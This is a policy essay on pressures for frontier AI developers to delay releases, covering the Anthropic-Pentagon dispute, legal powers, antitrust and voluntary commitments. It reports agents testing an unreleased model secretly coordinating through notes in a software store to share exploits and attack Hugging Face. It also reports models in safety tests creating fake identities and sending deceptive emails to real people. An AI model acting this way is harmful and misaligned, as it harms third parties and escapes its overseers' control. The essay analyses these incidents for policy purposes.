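Attackers can read these clues as easily as defenders can, and they now know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately, which suggests that other capable developers could do the same. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months.

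These arguments are stronger against some kinds of secrecy than others. Withholding the method for a time seems reasonable, because even a short head start helps defenders. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify now that informed outsiders have narrowed down the candidates. The research pause is the hardest to justify, because although it leaves less work for a spy to steal, it may also leave American defenders unaware of weaknesses that someone else finds next.

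### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have some reason to believe the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But his agency had learned of it from the NSA, and he did not say publicly how the agency had checked the mathematics. Companies are also acting as if the danger is real. Eight large technology firms endorsed the government's call to move faster, and Google and Mozilla brought forward their own plans.

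Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it is still far too slow to use. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have not offered anything like the certificate that Google published for its hidden circuits. If they had a practical attack, they could prove it by solving a public challenge without revealing their method, but a theoretical improvement would be much harder to demonstrate that way.

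The public also cannot verify the history of the disclosure. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The evidence for the research pause comes mostly from unnamed sources, and Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond to Reuters. Soghoian describes a shutdown that the NSA "already imposed", but the Reuters report he cites describes a request.

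## Do frontier AI developers face the same pressures?

Frontier AI developers face most of the pressures that persuaded earlier developers to wait, though the relative strength of those pressures differs. Federal grants matter little to them, and journal editors cannot delay a new model. But officials have shown that they will punish a company that refuses a demand, and foreign rivals may be only months behind.

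### Government money

NIH could stop a university laboratory's experiments by suspending its grants. No agency can stop a frontier AI developer's work this way, because private investors pay for the research. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by September 2026 Anthropic had also issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public.

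The government is a customer of these companies instead. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That is a small sum in an industry where leading technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Anthropic soon put its agreement at risk in an argument over how the Pentagon could use its model, Claude.

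### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of what can happen when a frontier developer refuses the government, though it was not about delaying a model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

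On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to comply. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose government systems to spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The ban threatened much more than one contract, because many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States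 Department of War*. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted, the Center for American Progress notes.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban.

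On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," one said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

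The government's best argument is that an army cannot rely on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which the California court agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

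The appeals ruling could affect other developers, since all frontier models are unpredictable. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

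Anthropic's refusal shows that a valuable contract does not guarantee compliance. But the government's response, which worked through the company's private customers, greatly raised the losses any developer should expect from refusing. The next company to receive a request will know this, even if the request is about a launch date rather than a weapon.

### Other legal powers

Officials could use several other powers against a developer, but none of the American ones is well suited to a pause. The June executive order gives the government no power to stop a public launch, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains.

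| Power | What officials can do | Limits as a way to delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | They do not restrict American users |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept and prioritise government orders | Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to stop sales |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Cases are slow and usually follow a harm or a broken promise |
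| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Penalise large developers that fail to publish safety plans or report serious incidents | The state cannot approve or block a release |
| European Union's AI Act | Require safety measures for the most capable models, fine developers, and order a model off the market | It covers only the European market |

Export controls are the fastest of these, but a developer could keep selling to Americans if it could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do. Whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export is also debatable, since the model never leaves its American server.

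The European Commission has the clearest power to withdraw a model, and under the AI Act's timetable it could begin enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026. It has also negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and confirmed an agreement on 1 June, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a less obvious source of pressure. Duball noticed that Trump left it out in September when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The following month, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC can sue companies that mislead customers, so it might have a case against a developer that publicly promises an outside safety audit and quietly skips it, even though the promise was voluntary.

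AI developers also face pressure from private lawsuits, which officials do not control. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of such claims gives a company a reason to delay a model it considers unsafe, even if no government has asked it to.

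### Are AI models protected speech?

If releasing a model counts as speech, an order to delay the release might be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedents come from cryptography. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason.

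This reasoning is harder to apply to a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading weights. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights and build on them, so publishing them communicates something even if no single number does. That argument is much weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access. The companies that officials most want to review therefore probably have the weakest claim.

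Whether a model's answers count as speech is a separate question. They look like speech, and users have a right to receive information, but no person chose the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

Anthropic's free-speech victory in California concerned what the company's executives had said about the government, so it does not settle either question. It suggests that a developer that criticises a request for a pause has some protection against punishment. But that protection is uncertain after the appeals ruling, which could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

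### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Developers don't need anyone's permission to publish a model, but they need enormous numbers of chips to train or run one, and most rent or buy them from a few companies. Anthropic, for example, has deals with Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Nolan. In principle, these suppliers could hold back every developer at once, as the editor of the *Physical Review* could nearly do with American physicists.

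In practice, cloud companies have little reason to cut off a developer. Tate lost nothing when he delayed a paper, whereas a cloud company would lose a very large customer. Google also builds its own frontier models, so a rival it cut off would have grounds to suspect its motives. Amazon has come closest, since its researchers wrote the report that led to the halt of Fable 5, but the government, not Amazon, stopped the model.

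Developers are also trying to depend less on their suppliers. OpenAI unveiled its own chip in June 2026, Meta has been developing several, and Anthropic is hiring a chip design team.

The government already uses these suppliers to restrict Chinese developers' access to computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that since 19 November companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese firms. A similar rule for American developers would need a different legal basis, because export law does not cover a Californian company that rents computers in Texas.

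### Professional norms

Many people who build frontier models think the industry should be able to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the Pentagon case.

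But these employees have less power to stop the work than the biologists of 1974 had. Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories, so they could promise to stop their own experiments. An engineer at OpenAI cannot halt a training run by signing a letter. The signatories asked the government to act and did not pledge to stop work themselves.

Employees can also lose their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three deny this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

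Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and a company needs to protect secrets that a spy or competitor could use. But the dismissals may discourage staff from telling outsiders about a danger, and reviewers rely on staff to tell them where to look. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, OpenAI employees had warned about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

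On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg drafted the commitment. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The document has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

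- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

None of these steps commits a company to delay a model or show it to the government. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

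The companies agreed those dates with a White House task force whose vice-chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo justifying the designation of Anthropic. A signatory considering ignoring the deadlines may therefore worry about the government's reaction as well as its moral reputation. The auditors could also help bring about a later pause, because a board that receives an independent report of a serious fault will find it harder to approve a launch, especially if a court might later read the report.

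### The prospect of a new law

Congress has not credibly threatened to legislate so far. Trump opposes a federal AI law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" in September. The Democrats' victory in the House elections may change this. One existing bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress describes another, the AI Kill Switch Act, as an early attempt to address the problem.

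Amodei wants a stricter law, which is unusual among the developers in this history. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

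Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies at least as well to voluntary arrangements. Critics of the White House's unpublished framework warn that it could also "enable regulatory capture". Small developers could at least read a published law and object to its rules.

The usual theory, that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law, fits Anthropic badly but might better fit the companies that signed the Joint Commitment. Its text says that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", so modest promises could become the model for a modest law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

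### What early review offers

Developers get more from government review than the physicists or virologists did. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. The NSA has information about foreign hackers that companies cannot get themselves. An early review also makes a sudden shutdown after launch less likely, and since Fable 5 that may be the largest benefit.

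A review could also help a developer in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard of care that courts and customers expect. The genetic engineering companies of the 1970s followed NIH's guidelines partly for this reason. A developer that skipped the review and then caused harm would have to justify its decision.

Government review also has drawbacks. A company has to give the government its most valuable secret, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms that protect their intellectual property before agreeing. The early users chosen as "trusted partners" may gain an advantage over their competitors. Developers outside the United States could face trouble at home for sending a model to an American intelligence agency.

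### What a month's delay costs

How much a government review sets a developer back depends heavily on whether its own staff can use the model during the review. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer and its foreign rival each take 120 days to build a model, and the developer is 90 days ahead. Only the developer submits its models for review, and each review takes 30 days.

If the staff can keep using the model, they start on its successor as planned. Every release comes 30 days late, so the lead falls to 60 days and stays there. If they cannot use it and work on the successor has to wait, each generation takes 150 days instead of 120. The lead falls to 60 days after the first review, 30 after the second and zero after the third. In practice older models could do some of the work, so the lead lost would be between these two cases.

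The framework's reported limits on staff access could therefore matter more to developers than the delay in sales. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which targets the use of one model to build the next, could also matter more. The starting lead in the example is realistic too, given the estimate that Chinese models are about 90 days behind.

American rivals who face the same review lose the same time, so the main difficulty is competition from developers who do not face it. Many of these developers publish open-weight models, which limit what a pause can achieve, because a dangerous ability that one company holds back for a month may be freely available by the end of the year. A company that pauses can also lose customers to these models. Nolan reports that even American companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model for review.

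Developers would lose less ground during a review if the government slowed these rivals down. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres. If that is right, the November chip rule may do more to make a 30-day review tolerable than any promise from the White House, but only while Chinese companies cannot find other chips.

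### Risks that arise before release

A frontier model can cause harm while it is still in the laboratory, whereas most of the earlier pauses were based on the assumption that the danger began when someone published a paper or sold a product. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May 2026, when agents that were testing an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. Over time the store became a kind of message board, where they shared partial exploits and divided the work.

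A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that. The recombinant DNA pause is a closer precedent than any of the delayed papers, because biologists also feared what might escape from an experiment. But they could name two types of experiment to avoid, while AI developers do not yet know which training runs will produce a model that breaks out.

A government that asks for early access to a model takes on some of the risk it wants to study, because testing can itself be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access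 and switched off important safeguards.

### Could companies agree to pause together?

A joint pause would solve much of the problem with rivals, but it could violate antitrust law. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by several companies to hold back their products looks very much like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a safety measure. The Court said that arguments against competition should be made to Congress.

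The biologists of 1974 did not face this obstacle because they were not selling anything. AI developers can get around it by deciding individually to wait, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, or by separately accepting the same government request. They can also lobby together for a law that binds everyone.

Sharing information about dangers is legally safer for companies than agreeing on launch dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that exchange details of software flaws, according to Ropes & Gray, but only within limits that they would need to check. The signatories of the Joint Commitment plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is probably lawful if they discuss only standards. If they began to discuss which products each would launch and when, they would need stronger legal protection than an informal agreement with the President.

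The Defense Production Act could give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims if they agreed to pause together. The act offers this defence to companies that join voluntary agreements that officials sponsor for national defence. Officials would have to argue that a pause served national defence, and show that they could not achieve its purpose with less harm to competition. Hegseth had threatened to use the same law to force Anthropic to supply its model.

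### Can reviewers judge a model in 30 days?

Thirty days is probably enough to run a prepared set of tests and learn whether a model can break into computer systems, but it is much less likely to be enough to show that the model's safeguards hold. Far longer testing of Fable 5 missed the gap that Amazon's researchers found.

It is harder still to learn why a model misbehaves. Researchers at the British institute, one of the most experienced testers in the world, said they still did not fully understand why the models had turned from their test environment to real targets. The British crop trials took three growing seasons to study a much narrower question.

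Companies must submit models that are nearly ready to launch, which lets officials test something close to the real product. But by then the developer has spent its money and set a launch date, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault can only ask for a late and expensive change. Evaluators who worked inside the company during training, as Amodei proposes, could raise problems earlier, though they might grow too friendly with the people they were checking.

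The choice of test also matters. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. Trump seems to doubt that outsiders can examine AI models effectively. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters in September. He was arguing for letting companies police themselves, but the difficulty he described is an equally good reason not to rely on a quick review.

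### Secret review and flexible review

More than 25 organisations, from the Center for American Progress to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House in September to publish its AI framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), argues that early access to frontier models gives the government power to keep them from the public, and that people must be able to see how it uses that power. Secrecy also leaves Congress to write a law without knowing how the existing system works.

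The lack of clear rules creates its own problems. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, warning that unexplained use of export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political output before allowing it to be sold. It has no evidence that this has happened, but such evidence might never emerge if the process is secret.

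Defenders of flexible review can point out that AI moves faster than formal rules. The government took almost fifteen months to replace its May 2025 order on dangerous biological research with a policy, but it settled its disagreement with Anthropic over Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Johnson said that technological change had already made a House report on AI obsolete. An informal arrangement is also easier to relax if the danger proves smaller than people feared, as NIH did with its guidelines. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the companies' self-regulation "in many ways a positive step", although it leaves questions open.

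There is also a good case for some secrecy. If developers knew exactly what was in the benchmark, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers could also use a detailed list of the reviewers' checks to work out what goes unchecked.

The need for secrecy applies to the test, while the critics object mainly to secret procedures. The coalition accepts that the government may withhold some parts for security reasons. Officials could keep the benchmark classified and update it every month while still publishing who reviews a model, how long they have, and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

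Judicial review is harder to do quickly. The Center for American Progress wants developers to be able to challenge any restriction in court. That would make officials more careful, but a ruling would rarely come in time to save a particular launch. On 9 March, Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington to review the company's designation, and the court agreed to expedite the case but ruled 200 days later.
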